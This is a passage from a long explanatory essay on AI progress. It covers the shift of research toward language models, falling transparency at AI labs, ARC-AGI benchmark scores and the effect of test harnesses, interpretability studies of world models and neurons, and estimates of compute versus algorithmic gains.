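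The measure covers all of computer science, so it can't show that AI itself has become narrower. If AI takes up a larger share of the subject, two papers picked at random will be more alike even if AI is as varied as before. Some of the change may also come from format. Computer science papers have become more standardised, and much of the apparent decline in biomedical papers disappeared once the team filtered out 105 standard phrases.

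Counts from AI conferences are more direct. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) examined 80,814 papers from five leading conferences.

| | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All papers | 8,733 | 19,800 |
| Papers with a language-model keyword | under 340 | 3,720 |
| Share of all papers | under 4% | 19% |
| All other papers | about 8,400 | 16,080 |

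The share of language-model papers rose about fivefold in three years, but the number of other papers nearly doubled. *Analyzing 16,193 LLM Papers for Fun and Profits* (2025) reports that by 2024, LLM papers made up more than 60% of papers at language conferences and about 20% at general machine-learning conferences. Many of the non-LLM papers are also about neural networks, so not all of them explore alternatives to deep learning.

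### Did OpenAI cost the field five to ten years?

François Chollet, who designed the ARC puzzles, said that OpenAI "basically set back progress to AGI by five to 10 years". *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet* (Afifi-Sabet, 2026) presents this remark as a criticism of the industry's overindulgence in LLMs.

Nobody can check the number directly, because it compares the real date of AGI with the date in a world without OpenAI, and both are unknown. But if LLMs had crowded out other research, we would expect fewer papers on other subjects, and at these five conferences there are many more. The timing also makes it hard to blame one company. Computer science was already becoming less varied in 2015, when OpenAI was founded, and the decline in variety has slowed slightly since 2021, even though ChatGPT appeared at the end of 2022.

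Paper counts might miss evidence for Chollet's view, because they don't show where the best-paid researchers went or who got the chips, and a thousand small projects may not make up for one large one that never happened. But the LLM boom has also paid for hardware and software that rival approaches use, and investors are now putting billions into companies that bet against LLMs. Khanbayov and Kurban's method for identifying topics about to grow quickly picks out world models for 2026 to 2028, though only 27% of its past predictions were right. The evidence supports a large shift of attention towards LLMs, but not a delay of five to ten years or any other specific length. If LLMs turn out to be most of the way to AGI, OpenAI sped up progress towards it.

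### What laboratories publish

The case for publication doesn't depend on which approach is right. Besiroglu and colleagues, for example, were able to correct the 2022 scaling law because the original paper included a detailed graph of its results.

Leading companies now disclose much less about how they build their models. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company reports the size of its training data or how much compute it used. The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 40 in 2025. In 2025, IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 36.

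The fall from 58 to 40 overstates the change, because the 2025 index used new indicators and added companies. But some companies did become less open. AI21 Labs disclosed its training compute in 2024 but not in 2025. Among the six companies scored in all three editions, Meta fell from first in 2023 to last in 2025, and OpenAI fell from second to fifth.

Companies were most secretive about their training data, their training compute, and how people use their models and with what effect. Outsiders would need the first two to judge how much of a model's improvement came from scale and how much from new ideas. Wan and colleagues also found that no company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it reported, so outsiders can't rule out memorization. Supporters of scaling have as much reason as sceptics to want this information, since it could show that their results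 didn't come from memorization.

Releasing a model for download doesn't solve the problem, because people can't tell from its parameters what data it was trained on. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included the description of training data required by the standard definition of open-source AI. It also describes a Swiss public consortium that released a national model with its data and training code, so organisations can publish everything if they want to. Companies have commercial reasons to withhold such details, and some could help people misuse a model, but neither seems a strong reason to withhold information about the overlap between training data and tests.

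### What humility recommends

Supporters of scaling can reply that they are the humble ones. Econlib says Sutton's Bitter Lesson is about "intellectual humility", because Sutton tells researchers to distrust their own theories of thought. The losers of DARPA's speech recognition contest had thought they knew what mattered. In this view, it is arrogant to tell a machine in advance that the world consists of objects, agents and causes.

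The two sides are modest about different things. Sutton doubts people's theories of how they think, while Henney doubts people's judgement of how far a success will extend. The two doubts are compatible, and Sutton more or less holds both, since he favours general methods but doesn't expect LLMs to be the answer.

Researchers who distrust their own theories have reason to prefer simple, general methods when there is plenty of data and a clear measure of success, because the learner can then discover what its designers didn't know. Go is the ideal case. When data is scarce, the method has to rely more on someone's assumptions. Lake and colleagues' handwriting program would have been worse if its designers had doubted their own ideas too much to build in knowledge of pen strokes.

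Caution about trends matters most when a forecast goes far beyond the data or predicts something other than what was measured. Using a loss curve to predict that a much larger model will do original science does both, whereas predicting the loss of a slightly larger model is fairly safe. Cheng and colleagues' two curves for reinforcement learning diverged only later, which shows that the earlier data may give little warning.

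The same caution applies to sceptics. Marcus argued in 2022 that the characteristic errors of neural networks had not changed since 1988, and he too projected a past trend into the future. Henney was also incautious when he called Gato a false summit at best. If nobody understands intelligence, sceptics have no grounds for being sure that scaling will fail.

Humility can't decide between the two sides without evidence about particular methods and tasks. It is a reason to fund more than one approach, but it doesn't determine how much each should get. A modest tone is worth very little by itself. A better sign of humility is being willing to say in advance what would count as being wrong. Amodei sounds like one of the least humble people in this debate, but he has given odds and a date for an AI that can do a human video editor's job, so anyone will be able to check whether he was right.

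## Whether high test scores show general ability

AI systems now get almost full marks on many tests that were far beyond them two years ago. People who expect scaling to succeed take this as a sign of growing general ability. Critics think scores are rising because developers train models on so much material that most test questions resemble something in it. Scores would rise under either explanation, so another record on a familiar test doesn't help decide between them. The two explanations predict different results when a model is given a kind of problem that nobody prepared it for.

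Chollet, who views intelligence as efficient learning, wanted his ARC-AGI puzzles to be that kind of problem. His ARC Prize foundation tests models on all three versions released since 2019.

### One puzzle

In the first two versions, a solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, each showing an input and the output that some rule makes from it. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the series, describes a puzzle whose inputs contain red lines. The outputs add light blue diamonds, with the red lines as their axes of symmetry. The solver has to work out this rule from two examples and then draw the diamonds for a new set of lines. The solver gets two attempts, and an answer with even one incorrect square is marked wrong.

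The puzzles require basic ideas such as objects, counting and symmetry, but no language or schooling. Each puzzle has a different rule and the final test set is private, so memorised answers don't help.

| | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch | November 2019 | March 2025 | March 2026 |
| Task | Grid puzzle | Grid puzzle with more steps | Game with unstated rules |
| Average person | 77% | 60% | Human play sets the 100% mark |
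| Best AI early on | Under 20% until 2024 | 8.6% in mid-2025 | Under 1% |
| Best AI, November 2026 | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100%, or 81.2% with standard software |

Individual people score much lower than 100% on ARC. The 100% often quoted for humans is the score of panels, in which somebody solves each puzzle.

### Three attempts to resist scaling

Version 1 remained unsolved for five years while language models grew enormously. In late 2024, OpenAI tested a preview of its reasoning model o3 on it. *ARC-AGI-2*, the paper that introduced the second version, reports that o3 scored 76% at about $200 a puzzle and 88% at about $20,000. (Vahdati and colleagues put the higher cost at $4,500.) The extra computation went into answering the puzzles, not into a bigger model. Most of the puzzles needed only one or two steps of reasoning, so a large enough search could solve them. By February 2026, Anthropic's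 Opus 4.6 scored 93% for $1.88 a puzzle.

The designers of version 2 therefore made each step of a puzzle depend on the one before, and made some rules depend on context. In mid-2025, the best score in a comparison by ARC Prize was 8.6%, from Claude Opus 4 at $1.93 a puzzle. By December, Opus 4.5 had reached 37.6% at $2.20 a puzzle (ARC Prize, 2025). Two months later, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think scored 84.6% at $13.62 a puzzle.

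Version 3 replaced the puzzles with games. Players get no instructions, so they must explore, infer the goal, build a model of how the game works, and plan (Chollet, 2026). They see a 64-by-64 grid and a set of legal actions. The score compares the number of actions a system takes on each level with a human baseline, and 100% means finishing every level at least as efficiently as that baseline. The baseline is the median among people who finished the level, so it excludes everyone who gave up.

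ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports dismal first results of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. In one common failure, a model correctly identified the local effect of an action but misread the game as a whole. In July GPT-5.6 scored 7.8%, which The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* called "scandalous". Two months later, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gave GPT-6 Astra a score of either 62.7% or 99.9%.

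### Why one model has two scores

The two scores come from different harnesses. A harness is the software that passes the game to the model and the model's moves back to the game. In ARC Prize's standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The alternative, a "provider adapter", also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses the conversation when it gets long.

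| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The newer figures come from ARC Prize's *Results* and Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026). OpenAI used the 99.9% figure in its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*. Constantin (2026) objected to this in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, and also reported that ARC Prize had revised five of its metrics after launch.

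That title goes too far. GPT-5.6 had scored only 7.8% in ARC Prize's own harness, so the model must account for a lot of the rise to 62.7% in two months. But the harness clearly matters too, as OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already shown with GPT-5.6. According to The Decoder, Chollet thinks general-purpose settings are fair if every customer can use them and nobody developed them for the test. This seems right, and human players also remember their reasoning from one move to the next. ARC Prize still thinks a future AGI should be able to manage with the standard harness.

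Some harnesses supply much more than memory. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) had models write each game's rules as a program, test the program against earlier events in the game, and use it to plan. They report 99% on the public games with unchanged models from before Astra. The figure is somewhat inflated, because they used another model to rerun any game that scored below 80 and kept the better result. The harness designers had also worked out a good method of investigation and given it to the models.

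Astra did part of this without such a harness. In its notes, it described each game in a compact code of objects, positions and rules, with plans such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2". With the adapter, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than machines in this respect.

In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) found it "extraordinarily vindicating" that an OpenAI product builds symbolic world models. But he had wanted researchers to add the symbolic techniques, and there is no public evidence that anyone gave Astra this notation. If Astra learned to write it, the result supports Botvinick's side of the argument with Lake at least as much as it supports Marcus. Marcus says the key question is how robust the ability is, and he expects trouble in open-ended, real-world tasks.

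### More with more, or more with less

Vahdati and colleagues, writing before most of this happened, were unimpressed by the scores of large models. Systems of every type did two to three times worse on version 2 than on version 1, which they took as evidence of a shared weakness in combining rules. Large models narrowed the gap, but at a much higher cost per puzzle. Some tiny systems did surprisingly well. The Tiny Recursive Model, with 7 million parameters, scored 45% on version 1, and CompressARC, with 76,000, scored between 20% and 34%. On this reading, large models improve their scores by using more resources, while a more intelligent system would do better with fewer.

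Some systems cost even less. Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes training a small transformer from scratch in an hour and a half on one consumer graphics card. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger solved 13% of the public version 2 puzzles without a neural network, for $0.000035 each.

The argument from the drop in scores between versions is weaker now that the drop has nearly disappeared. GPT-6.2 scores 98.5% on version 1 and 95.8% on version 2. The drop was never strong evidence of a fundamental limit, because the designers made version 2 harder on purpose. People's average scores also fell, from 77% to 60%, though the two averages come from different groups.

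The argument from cost is better, but it depends on when the cost is measured. Between Opus 4 and Opus 4.5, the score on version 2 more than quadrupled while the price per puzzle rose by 14%. The first high score on version 1 was extremely expensive, but a better score cost under $2 little more than a year later. With Astra in the standard harness, more reasoning made the whole test cheaper. Astra scored 17.5% for about $38,000 at the "low" setting and 62.7% for about $26,000 at the maximum.

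The cost of having a person do the task is also hard to determine. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $12.78 for each game they attempted, before bonuses. It also estimates that the energy a tester's brain used, priced as electricity, cost 0.067 cents a game. The first figure is about 19,000 times the second, so a model can look cheap or very expensive next to a person depending on which figure is used.

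A program that uses little computing power at test time doesn't necessarily learn efficiently. Case and Danger's program contains hand-made detectors for basic concepts, which are prior knowledge in Chollet's sense. The winners of the 2025 ARC competition, which limits the hardware entries can run on, needed hundreds of thousands of artificial examples to reach 24% on version 2.

The 2026 competition provides the best new evidence that systems can achieve more with fewer resources. Faisal reports that the winning entry, by Yi-Chia Chen, scored 91.25% on the private version 2 puzzles and can run offline. That score is close to those of the best commercial models. But the competition limits the resources used to run an entry, not those used to prepare it, so we would need to know how much training went into the winner before calling it a more efficient learner. A model with 76 million parameters,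 trained from scratch, scored 36% on the public leaderboard.

The researchers who wrote the survey have since built Tycho, a system that combines the two approaches. Its large model can have an executable model of a game built and tested. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists Tycho at 100% on the public demonstration games of version 3. The run cost $2,986 for 25 games, or about $119 each, roughly nine times what ARC Prize paid a person.

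### Making an old puzzle longer

Researchers can also look for coverage by making a familiar puzzle longer. Apple's *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) did this with four puzzles, including the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks to another peg, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2<sup>n</sup> − 1 moves, so three disks need 7 moves and ten need 1,023. The method stays the same, so a player who understands it should find ten disks more tedious but no harder to work out.

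"The Illusion of Thinking", a 2025 paper from Apple, tested the reasoning models of the time on puzzles that could be made larger. The models solved the small versions and failed completely beyond a certain size. As the puzzles approached that size, the models began to write less reasoning. Giving them the solution method made little difference. The Apple team concluded that the models had not learned to reason in a general way.

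Alex Lawsen, an AI researcher, objected that the models had to print every move, and that long solutions hit the limits on answer length. Some of the larger river-crossing puzzles also had no solution, but the models still got no marks for them. When Lawsen asked for a program that would print the Hanoi moves, the models could write one.

The objection about impossible puzzles is decisive for those puzzles. The objection about length is weaker, since the models often failed well before they ran out of space. Being able to write the program doesn't prove much either, because the Tower of Hanoi is a standard exercise in programming textbooks, and a critic could attribute that success to coverage in the training data too.

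Version 3 of ARC sets a related task that avoids this problem, because its games are new and their rules are hidden. Some require a player to keep track of a long series of moves. In one game, Astra's notes at frame 708 still recorded the player's position, what it was carrying and which way it was facing. In a separate test where it could run code, Astra wrote a maze solver for a game with guards, then added programs to handle combat and moving patrols. This counts against the idea that models can follow long procedures only if they have seen them before, though it doesn't show how Astra would do at printing 1,023 Hanoi moves.

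### DeepMind's list of abilities

ARC covers a small part of what people can do. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, proposes a much broader test based on ten faculties from cognitive science: perception, generation (producing speech, text or movement), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking), executive functions (such as planning), problem solving and social cognition.

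For each faculty, a system would take several private tasks in different formats, and an outside party would check the tasks and the results. A representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education would do the same tasks under the same conditions. The resulting profile would show what percentage of these people the system beats on each faculty. If a system beat 99% of them at reasoning but 20% at learning, a single average would hide its weakness in learning.

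The framework is based on cognitive science, which is used to choose what to measure, not to prescribe how to build a system. Burnell and colleagues say they care about what a system can do rather than how it does it, and that some aspects of human cognition may not matter for machines. Burnell's colleagues include Matthew Botvinick, who argued in 2017 that systems should learn their own models of the world. Someone who thinks scaling is enough could accept this test without changing their view.

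The framework is only a proposal so far, and the paper's example profiles are hypothetical. Good tests are scarce for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition, and critics say AI systems lack some of these abilities. A task that isolates attention in people may also measure something else in a machine. The framework tests whole systems with their built-in tools, so the argument about harnesses applies to it too.

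Burnell and colleagues also warn that such a profile can't replace tests on real work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met the group's standard for an employee, not even the two that lead its index of combined benchmark scores. Marcus would expect this result, but it comes from only one workplace.

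### A test that would separate the readings

To separate general ability from coverage, the test must be written after the model and its harness are fixed. Independent designers would invent several new kinds of task and adjust them until ordinary adults found them about as hard as the existing ones. Each system would attempt the tasks once, before its developers had seen them. A system with general ability should do about as well, relative to people, as it did on the familiar tasks. If its earlier scores came from coverage, it should do much worse, and scores should recover only in later models built after the format was known.

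The history of version 3 comes close to such a test, and the early results favoured the critics. In July GPT-5.6 scored 97.5% on version 1, 92.5% on version 2 and 7.8% on version 3. OpenAI's experiment showed that the harness caused some of that fall, and the new demands of exploring a game may also have contributed. Astra later succeeded on games outside the public set, so it can't simply have memorised the public ones. But by then the format had been public for months, and OpenAI has not said how much Astra practised on similar games. The result is good evidence that Astra can handle new games of a known kind, but much weaker evidence that it can handle new kinds of task.

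ARC Prize plans to launch version 4 of its benchmark in early 2027, and today's models can be tested on it the first day. Faisal reports that it will test whether systems can invent new ideas, so a low score could mean either that the models can't cope with an unfamiliar format or that they can't invent. The two sides would probably disagree about which. Tasks that people find no harder than version 3, in a format no developer has seen, would provide clearer evidence.

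## Whether scaled networks form concepts on their own

Test scores don't show how a model gets its answers. Of two models with the same score, one may have something like a concept of the problem and the other a large stock of shortcuts. If training at scale produces concepts and world models unaided, researchers don't need to design them in, and Botvinick's side of the argument with Lake is right. If it mostly produces shortcuts, models with good scores will fail when a task needs a concept they lack.

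### Reading a network and changing it

As a transformer processes a sequence, each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every item. To find out whether these numbers contain some fact, such as which piece stands on a square, researchers train a probe, a much smaller program that predicts the fact from the activations. If the probe succeeds on new cases, the activations probably contain that information.

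Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) warn in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that probing and similar methods can produce plausible explanations even of networks with random parameters. The title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner and found "activity" related to emotion, because the standard analysis did not correct for making many comparisons. To check a probe's result, researchers can run the same probe on an untrained network and compare.

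A fact can also be present in the activations without affecting what the network does. To test for an effect, researchers change the activations so that the probe reads a different fact, let the network finish its calculation, and check whether the output changes to match.

### A board from a list of moves

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, used both methods on Othello, a game in which two players place discs on an 8-by-8 board and capture each other's by trapping them in a line. They trained a small transformer to continue lists of moves. They didn't give it the rules or a picture of the board, and they represented each square with an arbitrary symbol, so the symbols didn't show that C4 is next to B4.

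After training on 20 million random games, the network ranked an illegal move first only 0.01% of the time. When the team chose one of the four possible opening moves and removed every game that began with it from the training data, the error rate was still only 0.02%, so the network had not simply memorised games.

A probe classified each square as empty, black or white with a 1.7% error rate, compared with about 26% for the same kind of probe on an untrained network. The team then altered the network's activations to change one disc. Judged against the altered board, the network's predicted moves contained an average of 2.68 mistakes without this change and 0.12 with it. The method worked just as well on boards that no legal game could reach, which can't have appeared in the network's training data.

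This probe was a small neural network. Simpler linear probes, which only take weighted sums of the activations, had failed. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found that those probes failed because they looked for black and white discs, while the network records whether a disc belongs to the player whose turn it is. A linear probe for "mine" and "yours" was right up to 99.6% of the time, and adding one fixed list of numbers to the activations was enough to flip a disc in the network's representation of the board.

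They also found that the network doesn't rely on the board alone. Late in the game, it often had the right moves at an earlier layer than the one where the full board could be read. Most empty squares may be legal moves at that stage of the game, so picking empty squares could work as a shortcut. Changing the network's internal board still changed its late moves, which suggests that it uses both the board and a shortcut.

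### The impossible streets of New York

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, argued that predicting legal moves is a weak test of whether a model has a world model. Suppose players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000. A program that picks columns at random, without tracking the board, makes a legal move more than 99% of the time. Vafa's team proposed a stricter test, in which a model should allow exactly the same continuations after any two sequences that lead to the same position.

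Researchers trained transformers on routes between 4,580 intersections in Manhattan. Each route gave a start, a destination and a list of compass directions. Some models learned from shortest routes, some from shortest routes computed with varied street weights, and some from random wandering. All chose a legal next turn almost every time. For new pairs of places, the model trained on ordinary shortest routes found the true shortest route in 97% of cases.

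The models did much worse on the same-position test, where a perfect map would score 1. When the team drew the map implied by the random-walk model's routes, it had streets pointing in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. A few errors alone don't explain this, because correct routes with directions randomly altered at the same error rate gave a much better map.

This matters when a model has to handle detours. When the researchers replaced about 1% of the turns with the legal turn the model ranked lowest, the shortest-route model's share of valid routes fell from 99% to 66%. When they replaced 10%, it fell to 6%. The random-walk model still produced valid routes about half the time when they replaced 75%.

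Two years later, *World Modeling in Transformers* (Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas, 2026) examined the same random-walk model and found an accurate map inside it. The model's activations identified almost every intersection, and a probe recovered the right next intersection for 89% of the legal moves tested. The map also affected behaviour. When the team changed the taxi's recorded position to a different intersection beside the destination, the model usually chose the right turn from there.

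The model's errors came from losing its place on the map. It stores thousands of intersections as overlapping patterns in a small part of its activations. On long journeys, the signal for the true position can weaken, and another intersection's pattern takes over. The model may then make a turn that is legal at that other intersection but not where the taxi is. Training journeys had typically started 9 moves from the destination, while those in the map test started 32 moves away. Beckmann's team partly fixed the problem by strengthening the correct signal, without changing the map. The share of journeys without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, and success with frequent detours rose from 63% to 72%.

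The reply doesn't work for the other two models. The table's last column gives the share of intersections that Beckmann and colleagues could identify from the activations at least 90% of the time.

| Training routes | Number of routes | Parameters | Same-position score | Intersections identified reliably |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 2.9 million | 89 million | 0.10 | 13% |
| Shortest, varied costs | 31 million | 1.5 billion | 0.05 | 17% |
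| Random walks | 91 million | 1.5 billion | 0.50 | 99.6% |

(Vafa's own probe had found the right intersection in 91% of examples from the first model. The new measure gives a quiet intersection as much weight as a busy one, which may explain part of the difference.)

The comparison is evidence against size as the deciding factor. The second model had 17 times as many parameters as the first and about 14 times as much training text, but its map was hardly better. The third had still more data, so the experiment doesn't fully separate variety from quantity. But variety looks like the better explanation, since predicting efficient routes requires little knowledge of the streets they avoid. A smaller random-walk model also made fewer illegal turns than the large one. The training objective mattered too. When the smaller model also had to predict its own next internal state, a task related to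 LeCun's proposal, the share of street connections that a probe could recover rose from 82% to 95%.

### Kepler without Newton

In the early 17th century, Johannes Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses, which predicted them well. Isaac Newton later explained the orbits by gravity, a force that also acts on other objects. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network that can predict orbits has also learned Newton's law.

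Researchers trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions. They then trained it further to predict the force on each planet, supplying the true force at 1% of the points in orbits from our own solar system. A network that already used something like Newton's law should need only a few examples, but this one predicted the forces poorly.

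Next they trained it on the strength of the force in 10,000 solar systems and had a program search for a formula that matched its answers. The right one is

F = G × m<sub>1</sub> × m<sub>2</sub> / r<sup>2</sup>

where F is the force, G is a constant, m<sub>1</sub> and m<sub>2</sub> are the two masses and r is the distance between them. For one sample of solar systems, the search found a force proportional to cos(cos(2.19 × m<sub>1</sub>)), which doesn't depend on distance at all. Each of the five samples produced a different formula. A comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities led to Newton's law every time.

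Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, blamed the earlier model's set-up. That model had received each coordinate as one of 7,000 arbitrary symbols, so it had to learn which symbols stood for neighbouring places, and it learned this only roughly. Liu's team supplied ordinary numbers instead and added noise in training to keep small errors from building up. They also varied how many past positions the network could use. With 100 positions, its activations contained the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly but the force less accurately. With only the last two, the reverse was true.

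So a general-purpose network can represent Newtonian forces, but it is much less clear that one would find them unaided. The team tried two positions because they already knew that Newton's law needs no more, and they kept the sun's mass fixed, which removes part of the problem. The ellipse version also made better long-range predictions, so training for accuracy alone would have favoured it. However, the restriction to two positions is very general, and of the kind Botvinick was willing to build in. Finding gravity from orbits alone is also a lot to ask of any learner, since even Kepler did not do it.

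Vafa and colleagues found something similar in Othello. When they trained models on new tasks, the models tended to treat different boards alike if they allowed the same next moves. Vafa and colleagues took this as a sign that the models lacked a world model. Beckmann's team found the same grouping among New York intersections but read it differently, because the model could still tell the intersections apart. The grouping is also useful there, since a model that mistakes one intersection for another with the same exits will still make a legal turn.

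### Tangled fragments or readable neurons

A network might have the right concepts but store them badly. In 2025 Akarsh Kumar, Jeff Clune, Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley proposed that ordinary training tends to produce "fractured entangled representation", in which the network stores one idea in several disconnected pieces (fractured) and things that should be separate interfere with each other (entangled). They compared tiny networks that each draw a single picture, such as a skull. Some came from a website where people had bred pictures over many generations by choosing the ones they liked. Others were trained in the standard way to copy those pictures. Both kinds drew the same pictures, but changing one connection in the bred skull network could open or close the mouth, while similar changes to the trained network tended to distort the whole picture.

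If large models are like this, more scale could raise their scores but leave their knowledge hard to extend or recombine. But a network that draws one skull is very different from an LLM, which has to use the same knowledge in many contexts. The comparison shows that networks with identical output can be very different inside, but applying this finding to LLMs is conjecture.

Work on neurons in late 2026 makes part of that conjecture less likely. A neuron here is a unit inside a layer that produces one number, its activation, and adds a fixed pattern to the network's state, scaled by that number. Many researchers had given up on studying individual neurons because they seemed to respond to unrelated things. The best-known example, a neuron in an image model, responded to both the fronts of cars and the faces of cats. The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more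 concepts than neurons packs unrelated concepts into the same neurons.

*Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, published by Nick Cammarata in October 2026, argued that the belief that neurons mix concepts was mostly mistaken. In the image model that first raised the concern, almost no neurons in the last layer made sense. After ordinary improvements to the design, with the same size and training data, 99% to 100% of them made sense. For Qwen3-32B, an open language model, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons have one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately. An apparent mixture is often a single concept that has grown. For example, one neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

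He calls this a working hypothesis, and the percentage depends on what counts as one job and on how many weak activations one includes. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, his colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire (Tigges, Kowal et al., 2026) tested a related model more formally. Using only a short description of a neuron, a second model could tell with 95% accuracy whether a passage would activate it. The comparison passages were random text, which made the task fairly easy. The researchers also accept that some neurons really do mix meanings.

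Other groups have found similar results. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, had already reported that a model's workings can be described as compactly with neurons as with features from separate networks trained to untangle it. At Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts to the output at the same moment in about 1% of sampled cases or fewer. This claim is narrower than Cammarata's, because a neuron can serve two unrelated facts while making only one contribution. One of their neurons, for example, adds the name "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the writer of the fourth Gospel. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, they used single neurons to steer models about as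 well as trained methods do, so the neurons affect behaviour in addition to matching a description.

Understanding each neuron in a network is not enough to understand the network, because how the neurons work together also has to be explained. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, the pseudonymous inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need for each token to keep their predictions almost unchanged. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the number rose from about 14,000 in the smallest model to 286,000 in the largest, although the share of neurons needed fell.

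The neuron results are stronger evidence against entanglement than against fracture. A neuron can have one clear function while many others represent parts of the same idea, and Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. They add that those neurons generally represent related concepts, so the fact is spread out but still intelligible. Superposition also remains. The New York model's intersections overlap in the combined activations, not in single neurons, and the overlap causes mistakes.

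### Machine understanding and the study of minds

The Othello network has some functional understanding of its game, since it responds correctly even to boards that can't occur in legal play. The random-walk taxi model has a map that it can't always use, and the first orbit model apparently had no single concept of force. So it makes more sense to ask which concepts a model has, and how far from its training they still work, than to ask whether it understands.

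These experiments support a qualified version of the scaling view. When predicting the data well requires a concept, training can produce it without anyone designing it, and varied data make shortcuts less useful. But good prediction doesn't guarantee the concept people had in mind, and adding parameters didn't produce it in the New York experiment. LLMs learn from far more varied material than any of these small networks, which is a reason for optimism. But people mostly write down finished answers rather than their wrong turns, so some of that material may be more like shortest routes than random walks. Nobody knows how often an LLM's knowledge resembles the Othello board and how often it resembles the orbit model's formulas.

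Cognitive scientists can record every unit in these networks, change any of them, and retrain the same learner with a different history, which they can't do with brains. The Othello work shows that a learner can learn to represent a board from moves alone, without a built-in idea of one. Its investigators had not expected the network to represent the board in terms of "mine" and "yours." These results don't establish that people learn the same way, but they can suggest what to test. In one training run that Beckmann and colleagues followed, the network learned legal turns and a sense of direction before it learned precise positions. Psychologists could test whether people learn a new city in that order.

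## How much past progress came from compute and how much from ideas

Networks learned an Othello board and a map of New York by themselves, but people had chosen the design, the training task and the data. The same is true of LLMs, so it is hard to divide the credit for their progress between compute and ideas. Supporters of scaling often attribute every improvement since GPT-2 to compute, including some that needed a new way of training, while people who stress ideas often credit the transformer with gains that appear only with a great deal of compute. We would need to know what the old methods could have done on the new computers, and nobody ran most of those experiments.

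### Putting a price on an idea

Researchers measure an idea by the compute it saves. Suppose an old method needs 10<sup>22</sup> operations to reach a certain loss and a new one needs 10<sup>21</sup>. The new method has a "compute-equivalent gain" of 10. If the largest training runs also grow a hundredfold in the same period, the combined effect is 10 × 100 = 1,000, equivalent to using a thousand times more compute with the old method. Because the factors multiply, researchers compare their logarithms. A thousand is three factors of ten. Compute accounts for two of them and the idea for one, so compute gets two-thirds of the credit.

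*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) fitted a scaling law to about 230 language models from 2012 to 2023. It adapted the law from Hoffmann's team so that each parameter and each token could count for more in later models. In the best fit, the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. From 2014 to 2023, better methods reduced the compute needed by a factor of about 22,000, while the physical compute used grew about a millionfold. On a logarithmic scale, compute accounts for 58% of the combined gain, with 6 factors of ten compared with 4.3 from better methods. A second calculation, which averaged how much each input reduced the error, put compute's share between 60% and 95%.

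They did not directly observe a 22,000-fold gain in their data. The figure also assumes that a new method saves the same proportion of compute at every scale, an assumption Ho and colleagues themselves doubted.

### An advantage that grows with the computer

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) compared small transformers with LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), an older design that reads text one word at a time. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute to reach an easy target, 29 times less to reach a harder one, and about 77 times less at the compute levels of 2017. When the researchers extrapolated to the compute of 2023, even an early transformer had a 352-fold advantage. The same idea seems to have become more valuable because people used it with more compute.

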